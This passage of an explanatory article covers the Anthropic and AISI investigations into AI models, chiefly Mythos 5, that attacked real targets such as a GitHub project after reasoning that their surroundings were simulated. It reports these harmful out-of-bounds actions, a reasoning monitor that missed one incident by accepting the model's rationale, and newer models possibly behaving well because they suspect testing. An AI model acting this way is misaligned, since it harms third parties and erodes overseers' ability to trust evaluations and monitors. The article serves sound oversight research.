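Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, one of these tools detected a signal that they were real. The tool's output can be fabricated, however, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

The written reasoning is still useful. In one experiment, the researchers wrote the first words of the unreleased model's reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model stopped its attack every time, and when they wrote that it was simulated, the model never stopped. For that model, at least, written reasoning could affect what it did next. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood the July incident without the written reasoning. They used it to choose which explanation to test, but could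 not confirm the explanation from the reasoning alone.

A monitor that accepts a model's reasons can make the same mistake as a person who does. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Python incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the incident reliably. The alarm in the July case was even simpler, because the security team reacted to where data was going, not to anything the agent had written.

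### Why do newer models attack less?

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models attack much less often than Mythos 5, but they differ on the reason. Anthropic suspects better training. It found that adding training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, though it could not find a single root cause of the behaviour in Mythos 5.

AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behave well because they suspect they are being tested. The possibility of a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs of the 100 scenarios, but it came up far more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning. AISI's researchers also read some of Opus 5.5's replays of the July incident and thought this suspicion might partly explain its clean record.

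These explanations are compatible. Anthropic's experiment is decent evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from that. Measuring the rest of the fall would require comparing the same model's behavior in situations it treats as tests and situations it treats as real. That is difficult because a model can identify a situation as a possible test without writing that down, and this year's models may recognize test scenarios that last year's models treated as real.

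Suspicion can also inflate the measured rate of attacks, because a model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more freely than it would attack a real one. When Anthropic rebuilt the Python incident as a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 did so roughly 80% of the time. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both sets of tests, but the newer models' rates differ so much between the two sets that neither gives much idea of how often those models would attack in a real task.

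### What an outsider can check

We can be fairly confident that the July attack happened, because the agent acted on GitHub, a public website, and GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agent's actions broke the site's rules. GitHub and AISI then worked together to remove what the agent had left behind. This was right for the people affected, but nobody else can now examine it.

The explanation is harder to check. AISI has published the instructions the agent received and the summary used in the replays, with every edit marked, so readers can see that the edits say what AISI claims and that the plan of attack is still there. But to protect the people involved, AISI has removed names, dates and descriptions of the project. One would need those details, among others, to judge whether a careful reader could have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Anthropic has released the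 transcript of the Python incident, so readers can compare its conclusions with a much fuller record.

To repeat AISI's replays, an outsider would also need access to Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards and to its full reasoning, which hardly anyone has. Someone could run the published summary on another model, but that would test the method more than the claim about Mythos 5.

The results also depend on other models. In AISI's experiments, Opus 5 helped to create the simulated world, judged what happened in it, and was one of the models under test. If it invented an unconvincing reply or called a harmless step an attack, the error affected the percentages. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its own work, where people read outputs that the judge models had flagged but could not check every verdict. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate,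 because a judge that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. This is a reason to trust the finding that 16 edits made no difference more than the exact figure of 60% in the invented scenarios.

AISI and Anthropic agree, which is somewhat reassuring because AISI has no product to defend. But they worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings along the way, so their investigations were not fully independent. Both have asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review. AISI said in October that it was sharing the July transcripts and related access with METR. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the other four incidents lets METR see transcripts from beyond those incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. With that access, reviewers could label a sample of runs by hand before looking at the judge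 model's verdicts and read the details that AISI had to remove.
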